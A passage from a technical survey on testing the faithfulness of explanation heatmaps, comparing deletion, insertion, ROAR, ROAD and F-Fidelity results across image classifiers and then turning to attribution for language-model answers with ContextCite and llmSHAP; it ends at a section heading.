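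The RISE paper does report one comparison with human annotations, the pointing game, which measures how often a heatmap's highest point falls inside the box around the object. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, RISE scored 87.3% for VGG16, compared with 80.0% for the best competing method. For ResNet50, it scored 88.9%, slightly below CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, which scored 90.6%.

### What the tests can tell apart

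The three-patch image has six possible rankings. Since A and B are interchangeable, these reduce to three cases. The table assumes that both tests remove a patch in the same way:

| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Deletion score (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.55 | 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75 |
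| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75 |
| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.55 |

For the order A, B, C, the deletion score is the average height of three equal strips: (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.15)/3 = 0.55. Removing C before B keeps the model's score at 0.9 for longer and raises the deletion score to 0.75. Insertion gives these two orders the same result, because the model's score is already at 0.9 once A is back. Deletion gives the same result whether C comes first or second, so both tests are needed to show that A, B, C is the best order.

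When both tests use the same replacement for missing patches, inserting patches from most to least important produces the same images as deleting them from least to most important, in reverse order. The original tests don't correspond exactly, because insertion starts from a blurred image and deletion sets pixels to zero.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, point out that both scores depend only on the order of the attributions, so neither test uses their size or sign. The RISE values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.75 get the same scores as 100, 99 and −5 if the tied first patch is ranked ahead of the second. So do −1, −2 and −3, which would imply that every patch counts against the class. Infidelity would penalise such errors, because it compares the attributions with the actual changes in the score.

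In the sickness score example, deleting either symptom first raises the score from 2 to 5, and deleting the other lowers it to 0, so the area under the deletion curve is 3. The insertion score is also 3. Every attribution for this patient therefore gets the same deletion and insertion scores, whether it assigns the symptoms +1 and +1, −3 and −3, or +100 and −98.

Because the deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the attribution values, they can compare RISE, Grad-CAM and SHAP without converting them to a common scale. A RISE map contains a large constant, Grad-CAM's values have no natural unit, and SHAP values add up to a difference in the score. The evaluator still has to decide how to rank negative values. Sorting by signed value puts evidence against the class last, while sorting by absolute value can put it first, and the two choices can produce very different curves.

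### The results from 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet's validation images, explaining the class to which the network gave the highest probability:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
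| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

The sliding-window method covers one square of the image at a time and records how much the score falls. RISE did best in all four columns. Its results varied little between three runs with different random masks, except for deletion on VGG16, where its lead over LIME was 0.0034, not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.0025.

The comparison favoured RISE in two ways. RISE used 8,000 masks for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16, while LIME used its default of 1,000 samples and the sliding window only 441 positions. LIME also gave every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so it could not rank the pixels within one. A fairer comparison would have given LIME as many model runs as RISE.

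RISE also builds its maps by setting parts of the image to zero and recording the score, so the deletion test gave it the kind of advantage that LIME had in ERASER's word-deletion tests. This doesn't explain the whole result, because LIME and the sliding window also hide parts of the image, and the insertion test uses blurring. But a test that removed evidence differently might produce a different ranking.

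Insertion scores are better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, but all four methods have worse deletion scores on ResNet50, perhaps because a stronger classifier still recognises an object after more of it is removed. Petsiuk and colleagues nevertheless describe the values as better for ResNet50, and they find this intuitive because it is the better classifier. Since a deletion score depends on the model as well as the explanation, it makes sense to compare explanations only when they explain the same model.

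### Later comparisons of RISE, LIME and SHAP

The 2018 table did not include SHAP. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, tested it along with RISE and LIME on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. They also introduced a method based on HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence. Like RISE, it hides random cells of a 7 by 7 grid, but it rates each cell by how strongly the model's score depends on whether the cell is visible. Each entry in the table gives the deletion score, then the insertion score:

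| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.186 / 0.472 | 0.258 / 0.273 | 0.186 / 0.223 | 0.148 / 0.384 | 6.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 / 0.480 | 0.165 / 0.393 | 0.164 / 0.367 | 0.149 / 0.383 | 4.1 |
| RISE | 0.114 / 0.554 | 0.106 / 0.485 | 0.113 / 0.439 | 0.115 / 0.443 | 8.4 |
| HSIC | 0.105 / 0.481 | 0.099 / 0.395 | 0.094 / 0.366 | 0.093 / 0.392 | 1.7 |

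RISE beat LIME and Kernel SHAP on every network in both tests. HSIC had better deletion scores than RISE but worse insertion scores on all four networks, and it took about a fifth of the computing time.

Novello and colleagues measured a RISE insertion score of 0.554 for ResNet50, compared with 0.727 in the 2018 study. One likely reason for the difference is that they started from a black image instead of a blurred one. The two studies also used different images and software, so their scores are not directly comparable.

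RISE's lead over SHAP did not extend to object detection, where a model must also locate each object. Novello and colleagues tested a version of RISE for detectors on 1,000 images, with 5,000 samples for each explanation. This version scored 0.074 on deletion and 0.634 on insertion, while Kernel SHAP did slightly better on both, with 0.070 and 0.646.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods, including RISE and LIME, on eight networks, seven of which were vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. It did not use deletion or insertion scores. In the pointing game, LIME scored higher than RISE on six networks, lower on one and the same on one. RISE was much more stable than LIME on every network when the input changed slightly. Method rankings were only weakly correlated between networks, with an average rank correlation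 of 0.35. These rankings concern where the maps peak, not their faithfulness, but they are a reason not to assume that the order found on ResNet50 and VGG16 in 2018 holds for newer networks.

### Scores from 2026

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used deletion and insertion to test 11 methods, but not RISE, LIME or SHAP. It tested them on three models: ResNet-50, a vision transformer called ViT-Base, and the image encoder of CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and texts. The study drew 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and computed the scores only for images that the model classified correctly.

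The table gives selected scores from *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, again listing deletion before insertion. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided IG is a version of Integrated Gradients that adapts its path to the size of the gradients.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.086 / 0.187 | 0.163 / 0.257 | 0.093 / 0.173 |
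| Integrated Gradients | 0.055 / 0.320 | 0.143 / 0.404 | 0.068 / 0.298 |
| Guided IG | 0.038 / 0.279 | 0.068 / 0.390 | 0.065 / 0.307 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.083 / 0.564 | 0.142 / 0.406 | 0.067 / 0.360 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.058 / 0.501 | 0.150 / 0.493 | 0.068 / 0.397 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.165 / 0.630 | 0.138 / 0.525 | 0.248 / 0.384 |
| Sliding window | 0.073 / 0.248 | 0.192 / 0.354 | 0.145 / 0.289 |

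On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods and the worst deletion score. Guided IG had the best deletion score but came seventh on insertion. A researcher who reported only one test could therefore present Grad-CAM as either the most or the least faithful method for the same network and images. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM was again best on insertion but came fourth on deletion, so the conflict between the tests depends on the model.

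Schinagl and colleagues also tested vision transformers, and on ViT-B/16 they found Integrated Gradients better than Grad-CAM on both tests, the reverse of the ViT-Base result in the table above. Integrated Gradients scored 0.186 on deletion and 0.554 on insertion, compared with 0.286 and 0.498 for Grad-CAM. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged each score over black, grey and blurred replacements. The choice of replacements may explain some of the disagreement. So could the layer from which Grad-CAM takes its activations, which Novello and colleagues note has a huge effect on the quality of the explanation.

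The main purpose of *Learn to Rank* was to train a network to produce heatmaps with good deletion and insertion scores. Training needs an objective that changes smoothly, but a ranking jumps when two pixels swap places. Schinagl and colleagues replaced the ranking with a smooth approximation, in which a pixel can be partly in one position and partly in another. Their network, AHA, learns from the explained model's scores on the resulting images. Once trained, it produces a heatmap for an image in 0.016 seconds and can improve it with a few more training steps on that image.

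| Method, on ViT-B/16 | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS, which removes sets of image patches | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.55 |

With the extra steps, AHA had the best scores of the ten methods and variants in the study. This shows that its training worked, but good scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness when the method was trained to achieve them. Schinagl and colleagues call the two tests proxies for the quality of an explanation. They also report that AHA did well on other measures, including agreement with object outlines, although that is more a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

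The tests are also used beyond image classifiers. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which calls them the "RISE" metrics, applies them by removing and restoring the input tokens of a model that reasons about images and text.

### Why the two tests favour different maps

Novello and colleagues suggest that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. Deletion starts from the full image, so a map does well if the first few pixels removed are the ones the model depends on most. Insertion starts from an image with little or no usable detail, and a broad map helps the model recognise the object by restoring the surroundings of an important spot as well as the spot itself.

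They tested this by changing the grid size of their own method on MobileNetV2, since a finer grid produces a sharper map. Changing the grid from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but lowered the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. Because the method and the network stayed the same, this is better evidence than a comparison between RISE and HSIC, which differ in more than sharpness.

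Kowsar and colleagues give a similar explanation for their ImageNet results. Grad-CAM concentrates on the object's region and quickly restores the model's confidence, while sparse or noisy gradient maps restore it slowly. The model may not recognize a dog from a thousand pixels scattered over it, even if each pixel is important.

The tests can also conflict because breaking a pattern requires different patches from completing one. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the model gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if the head and body of at least one dog are visible, and 0 otherwise. There are four patches, and only two kinds of ranking:

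| First two patches in the ranking | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Head and body of the same dog | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| One patch from each dog | 0.34 | 0.34 |

A ranking that starts with a patch from each dog scores better on deletion, because removing these patches leaves no complete dog, whereas one that starts with a whole dog scores better on insertion, because the model can then recognise it. No ranking is best on both tests, even though the model is simple and both tests use the same replacement. Some researchers, including Schinagl and colleagues, subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. Here the difference is zero for both rankings, so it does not show that the tests disagree.

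A deletion score can also be good because removing pixels disturbs the classifier in ways unrelated to the content of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking pixels independently in RISE because scattered changes can have this effect. The deletion test makes such changes when the heatmap is a scatter of single pixels, so some of the low deletion scores of gradient methods may come from this disturbance instead of from finding the right evidence. Schinagl and colleagues were concerned about the same effect in training, so they had AHA learn from blocks of pixels.

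The preference for sharp or broad maps doesn't hold on every dataset. In the 2026 benchmark, Grad-CAM's result on breast ultrasound images was the reverse of its result on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, it had the best deletion score of the 11 methods, 0.411, and the worst insertion score, 0.474. The test set has only 156 images, so the reversal may be partly due to chance. Seven of the other methods had deletion scores above 0.85, so the model stayed confident through most of the pixel removal. When a model gives a nearly blank image a high score, the deletion curve has little room to fall, whatever the heatmap.

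Novello and colleagues prefer deletion when the tests disagree. Most of the difference between heatmaps comes from the first few steps, which in deletion involve images close to the original. Insertion begins with an artificial image, whose colour or blur may affect the result. *Back to the Baseline*, however, tried nine replacements and found that deletion's rankings of attribution methods changed too much with the replacement to be reliable, both for a ResNet50 network and for a vision transformer. The insertion rankings were more stable, especially for ResNet50.

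## Whether deletion and insertion scores measure faithfulness

The deletion test treats a fall in the model's score after the top-ranked pixels are removed as evidence that the model relied on those pixels. But the score may also fall because a photograph with thousands of missing pixels is unlike the images the model was trained on, whichever pixels are missing. The insertion test has the same weakness, since most of its images are partly blank or blurred.

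Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones, so this random ranking of pixels would have scored very well on a deletion test. When they trained the same kind of network on photographs altered in this way, its accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and missing information cannot explain most of the first network's failure.

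The amount of disturbance may depend on the heatmap, as with the scattered pixels of gradient methods, and this could change how the methods rank. A disturbance that was the same for every heatmap would be less serious because it would preserve the ranking. Most attempts to fix the tests either prepare the model for missing pixels or make the missing pixels less noticeable.

### Retraining the model

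Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which works as follows:

1. Use the original network to compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's pixels, most important first, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

They did this for shares from 10% to 90%, training five networks each time. A good ranking should make accuracy fall sharply.

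On all three datasets, and at every share of pixels removed, removing pixels in the order given by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation (a version of gradients that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. Without retraining, all three methods had seemed to work. SmoothGrad did no better than random either, but a variant that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them did far better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result for small photographs from CIFAR-10. With rankings from Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, retrained accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

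ROAR tests a different model from the one the heatmap explains, so these results are weaker evidence against the methods than they appear. If the original model uses only one of two identical features, as in the earlier example, a faithful ranking puts that feature first, but a model retrained without it can use the copy and lose no accuracy. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features than a measure of a particular model. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common description of faithfulness measures because it changes the model.

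Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original and that redundant features can hide the loss of informative pixels. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This is reasonable, but it does not help interpret results where accuracy stays high.

Their own check on artificial data shows the difference between the two questions. Each example had 16 features of the form

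$$x_i=\frac{a_i z}{10}+d_i\eta+\frac{\varepsilon_i}{10},$$

where the sign of *z* decides the label, η is noise that all the features share, and ε<sub>*i*</sub> is further noise. Only four features had a non-zero *a<sub>i</sub>*, so only those four contained information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With ROAR, it held until all twelve were gone.

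They count this as a success for ROAR. But with enough data, the weights of their least-squares model are proportional to

$$a_i-d_i\,\frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2+0.01},$$

which is generally not zero for the twelve uninformative features. The model uses them to cancel the shared noise in the other four. It really did rely on them, so the rapid fall without retraining was partly correct about the model, while ROAR was correct about the data.

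### Information in the shape of the holes

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates another problem with retraining, using a simple task. A network must classify images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap highlights the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a hole in the same place. The retrained network can then use the position of the hole to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

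They describe this leak with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If *C* is the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third offsets the second. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, a network can work out the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and no longer offsets the second.

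Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks, without any pixel values, to test how much the masks reveal about an image's class. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their remedy is to disguise each removed pixel by replacing it with a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for those pixels together. They then add a little random noise to make the replacements harder to detect.

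They tested eight attribution methods, each a version of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, by removing either the most or the least important pixels first. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of the methods. The rank correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. Disguising the removed pixels raised these correlations to 0.61 and 0.58. It also made the rankings depend much less on retraining. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84.

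Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. ROAD also returns to testing the original model, which matters more than speed for measuring faithfulness.

However, the evidence for ROAD mostly shows consistency, and two tests can agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already found that smoothing alone could raise one method's ROAR results to the level of Grad-CAM's. ROAD may favour blurry maps partly because of how it fills in removed pixels. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the neighbours of an isolated missing pixel nearly restores it. Removing the same number of pixels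 in one block destroys more information, because most of them no longer have intact neighbours.

### Preparing the model with random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts masked. Because these masks don't depend on any explanation, they cannot leak class information the way ROAR's masks do. The same fine-tuned copy can also be used to test every explanation method.

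The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, but never more than the copy was fine-tuned to handle. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and fine-tuning removed up to 10% of them, or 100 pixels. If the explanation contains 400 pixels and the test would normally remove half, F-Fidelity removes 100 pixels instead of 200. A second measurement removes low-ranked features under the same limit.

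To check the test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to heatmaps from an established method. They therefore knew the correct order in advance, and a valid test should rank the maps from least to most noisy. The table shows how well each test recovered that order when it removed the most important pixels, where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse. R-Fidelity also removes a random part of the explanation, but it uses the original model and has no fixed cap. Squared SmoothGrad is the variant that did well in ROAR.

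| Test | CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The older tests did alarmingly badly on Grad-CAM with CIFAR-100, ranking the noisiest maps near the top. Noise breaks Grad-CAM's compact regions into scattered pixels, and removing these may disturb the original classifier more than removing a compact region. The leak is a likely cause of ROAR's error, because removing the pixels a clean map selects leaves a recognisable hole, and noise hides its outline. F-Fidelity was the only test that got the direction right in all four cases, but R-Fidelity did as well in three of them, so most of the improvement in those three did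 not require fine-tuning.

All four tests recovered the correct order perfectly when they removed the least important pixels first. Removing pixels in this order is closer to what insertion measures, which suggests that the off-distribution problem does not affect both kinds of test equally.

F-Fidelity has a milder version of ROAR's problem, since fine-tuning can change which features the copy uses. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by fine-tuning the language model with masks before explaining it, so the explained model and the tested model are the same. Performance did not decline on any of 16 datasets. But this only helps people who can still change the model, not an auditor who needs to explain a system already in use.

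### Whether the scores are consistent

A test that ranks methods correctly on average may still be unreliable for judging a single heatmap. A doctor looking at one scan wants to know whether the explanation of that scan is faithful. ROAR cannot show this because it measures accuracy across a dataset.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods that psychologists use to check the reliability of their tests. They treated each image as a judge that ranks several explanation methods, and measured the agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

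$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement and *D<sub>e</sub>* the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are no more alike than random ones. They also checked whether different metrics gave similar scores to the same maps, and whether the scores of different methods rose and fell together across images.

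They used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 86% accuracy, four explanation methods, including Deep SHAP, and an edge detector that ignores the classifier. Their metrics included the effect of removing pixels from highest to lowest attribution, the effect of removing them in the reverse order, and the correlation between a pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel alone. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's mean or random colours.

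The study found that metric scores varied widely between images, depended on implementation details and could be statistically unreliable for individual maps. The metrics also did not measure the same notion of faithfulness. Some of the variation between images may reflect real differences in how well a method works on them. But if a metric's ranking of methods is largely unpredictable from one image to the next, a small difference in average scores is a weak reason to trust one method's explanation of a new image over another's. The study tested only one small network and changed single pixels, so it does not show how unreliable the metrics are for larger models.

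### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the replacement can matter in a medical application. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The data contained 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and they kept 116 for testing. They compared seven methods for making heatmaps. Five are class-specific, meaning they explain the score for a chosen class, and the other two use only the transformer's attention weights.

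The deletion test removed patches in steps of 5%, and Poolpol and colleagues tried four ways of removing them. The first two replaced them with "black" or "white" patches, whose values were ten standard deviations below or above the mean, outside the range of the test scans. The third used the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the selected patches inside the transformer, so the model computes its output from the other patches and needs no replacement value.

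The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) for the five class-specific methods. Gradient Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR combine attention weights with gradients in different ways, and HiResCAM is related to Grad-CAM.

| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
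| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods score between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random ranking scores 0.355. The test cannot tell any of them from chance. With attention masking, the random ranking scores 0.512 and every method does clearly better. (The study also gives GMAR a score of about 0.446 for attention masking elsewhere, so that entry is uncertain.)

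Grad-CAM's score hardly changes between these two tests, from 0.347 to 0.336, so reporting only Grad-CAM would hide the disagreement between them. The random ranking shows the disagreement, because black patches lower the model's confidence almost as much wherever they are. With three classes, a model that ignored the scan would have an average confidence of about 0.33, so the score of 0.355 suggests that a few black patches made the model's output nearly useless.

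Poolpol and colleagues conclude that replacing patches with a fixed intensity makes the methods look similar to a random ranking, probably because it creates strong off-distribution artefacts. Their results support this only for black patches. Grad-CAM beats the random ranking by 0.176 with attention masking, 0.153 with the lowest intensity and 0.077 with white patches. The lowest intensity may work nearly as well as attention masking because it already occurs in the scan. But white patches are as far from the mean as black ones and still separate the best methods from chance, so distance from normal values cannot be the whole explanation.

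They prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely. This is a good reason, but the method works only for transformers, and a model trained on complete scans may still behave unusually when patches are missing. A wide gap between methods' scores also does not prove that the test ranks them correctly.

Part of the advantage of the best methods came from explaining a specific class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and its confidence interval overlapped the random ranking's. The two attention-only methods scored 0.407 and 0.413. Comparing them with ordinary Grad-CAM would therefore have been unfair. However, the averaged version also handled negative gradients differently, so averaging may not explain the whole change.

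The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. An explanation can be faithful to a bad model, so this does not invalidate the study, but it makes it less certain that the same methods would outperform the others on a stronger model. The test set was also small, and the confidence of a three-class model that is often unsure has less room to fall.

### High scores through different internal features

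Even with realistic replacements, a model could give a partly restored image a high score by using internal features that played little part in its original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this "pathway rerouting". The insertion test cannot detect rerouting because it records only the model's output.

One method optimises heatmaps directly for the insertion score. At each of five levels of removal, it adjusts a mask to maximise the model's score, keeping smaller restored regions inside larger ones. It then averages the masks to produce one heatmap.

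They then checked whether the high scores depended on the features behind the original prediction. For each photograph, they looked at a late layer of the network and switched off one channel at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss lowered the predicted class's probability most, until the probability had fallen by more than half. A channel is a set of units that detect the same kind of pattern across the image. They repeated the insertion test with all these channels switched off and calculated the share of the score that survived:

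$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score with the channels switched off}}{\text{ordinary insertion score}}.$$

A high ρ means that the heatmap can produce a high score without the channels that supported the original prediction. The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs, with VGG16 before ResNet50 in each cell:

| Heatmap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Surviving share ρ |
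|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.431 / 0.480 | 0.103 / 0.125 | 0.357 / 0.382 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.563 | 0.102 / 0.139 | 0.388 / 0.433 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.185 / 0.207 | 0.793 / 0.822 |
| Optimised with a constraint | 0.512 / 0.590 | 0.117 / 0.121 | 0.360 / 0.422 |

The optimised maps had by far the best insertion scores, but they kept about 80% of their score with the channels switched off. The other methods kept between 36% and 46%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels barely changed the scores, so the difference was not simply due to damaging the network.

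Zhang and McMillan also replaced the photograph with an all-black image. The optimisation still made the networks predict a requested class in at least 92.8% of cases. With the photograph gone, the evidence for the class must have come from patterns that the optimisation created.

The last row of the table uses a constraint called ClipGrad, which blocks any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value for the original photograph. ClipGrad brought ρ back into the normal range, and the insertion scores were still higher than those of RISE and Grad-CAM. It also reduced the success rate with black images to 0.1% or less for every network tested.

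These experiments show that a high insertion score does not guarantee that the model used the same internal features as before. They do not show that RISE or Grad-CAM scores well by rerouting, since neither optimises the insertion score and both had low values of ρ. Rerouting is a greater risk for methods that train on the test. The optimised maps had the worst deletion scores in the ImageNet comparison, but the deletion test might not detect rerouting in a method such as AHA, which trains on both tests.

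The internal measure also has limits, because switching off channels can itself put the network in an unnatural state. Zhang and McMillan also tested a vision transformer, removing image patches instead of channels. There, ρ was 0.453 for the optimised maps and slightly higher for two established methods, so it could not single out the rerouting. They did not test whether ROAD's replacements would prevent the effect.

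An optimised map may still correctly show which pixels are enough for a high score. But most people read a heatmap to learn what the model used in the original photograph, and for that purpose the map is misleading.

### What a random baseline can rule out

Deletion and insertion scores can still help reject poor explanations, but every method must be tested with the same images, target classes, step size and replacements for removed pixels. Scoring a random ranking shows how much of the score comes from removing any pixels at all, and repeating the test with several replacements shows whether a result depends on one of them.

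A fixed protocol can make results repeatable. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran ROAD with three random seeds and one fixed way of filling in pixels. The standard deviations were at most 0.003, so the random noise in ROAD had little effect. This doesn't show that another way of filling in pixels would give the same ranking.

The MRI study gives more direct evidence in defence of the scores. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout clearly beat the random ranking with three of the four replacements, so their success does not depend on one artificial colour. Comparison with the random ranking showed that the black-patch test was uninformative and that the averaged version of Grad-CAM was barely better than chance. A well-designed test also put Zheng and colleagues' noisy maps in the right order, even though nobody knew exactly which pixels the classifier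 used.

A random control can also help show whether a deletion result is meaningful. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) studied models that detect unusual events in surveillance video. They described each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, removed parts of the graph and regenerated the features that the models receive. Removing the chains of events that led to an outcome changed the scores of all six models far more than removing the same number of random parts, although both disturbed the features about equally. The difference disappeared when they trained their system without one of its objectives, which shows that an explanation can fail this test.

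Matching the number of removed parts may not make a comparison fair for photographs. Removing single pixels in random order leaves holes scattered across the image, while following Grad-CAM's ranking removes a compact region. If scattered holes disturb the network more, the random ranking can score better even when Grad-CAM has highlighted the right evidence. A fairer control would remove regions of similar size and shape from random places. Hooker and colleagues also used an edge detector as a control, which is useful because its maps look sensible but contain no information about the model.

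Beating these controls shows only that a ranking contains some information about what affects the score. In the MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both had a deletion score of 0.336 with attention masking, but their maps differed noticeably for scans without a lesion.

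## Attribution and faithfulness tests for language models

An evaluator can delete a word from a text without putting a black patch in its place, as might be done with a photograph, but the deletion may leave a broken sentence. That sentence can be as unusual for a language model as a blacked-out photograph is for an image classifier. Deletion also can't remove what a large language model learned in training, and the model often outputs text instead of a single score.

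### Choosing a score for a written answer

If a language model only has to choose a label, such as "positive" or "negative", the score can be that label's probability. A free-text answer needs an extra step. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain answers to questions about a supplied document. They let the model write a response, then keep that response fixed and calculate how probable it is when parts of the document are missing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response with tokens *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>*n*</sub> is

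$$f(v)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C_v, Q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}),$$

where *Q* is the question and *C<sub>v</sub>* contains the parts of the document that the mask *v* keeps. To explain one statement in a longer response, they multiply only the probabilities of that statement's tokens.

ContextCite fits a linear surrogate with the Lasso, much as LIME does. It fits the surrogate to log(*f*/(1 − *f*)) instead of the probability *f*, because a weighted sum can fall outside the range 0 to 1. It also gives every sample the same weight, so there is no kernel width to choose.

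Using a fixed response makes the score depend on exact wording. If removing a sentence makes the model write "it is freezing" instead of "temperatures are very low", the score falls even though the meaning is the same. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) lets the model write a new answer for each set of features and scores its similarity to the original answer by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This works even if the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, but the attributions also depend on the embedding model.

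Generating new answers also adds noise, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. With two features, *a* and *b*, the score for *a* alone has a weight of +1/2 in the Shapley value of *a* and −1/2 in that of *b*. If the two values are calculated from separate runs that score 0.7 and 0.5, these terms don't cancel, and the sum of the attributions is off by 0.1. Naudot and colleagues store the first result for each set of features and reuse it. The attributions then add up correctly, but they still depend on what the model happened to write the first time.

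### How many runs a few hundred features need

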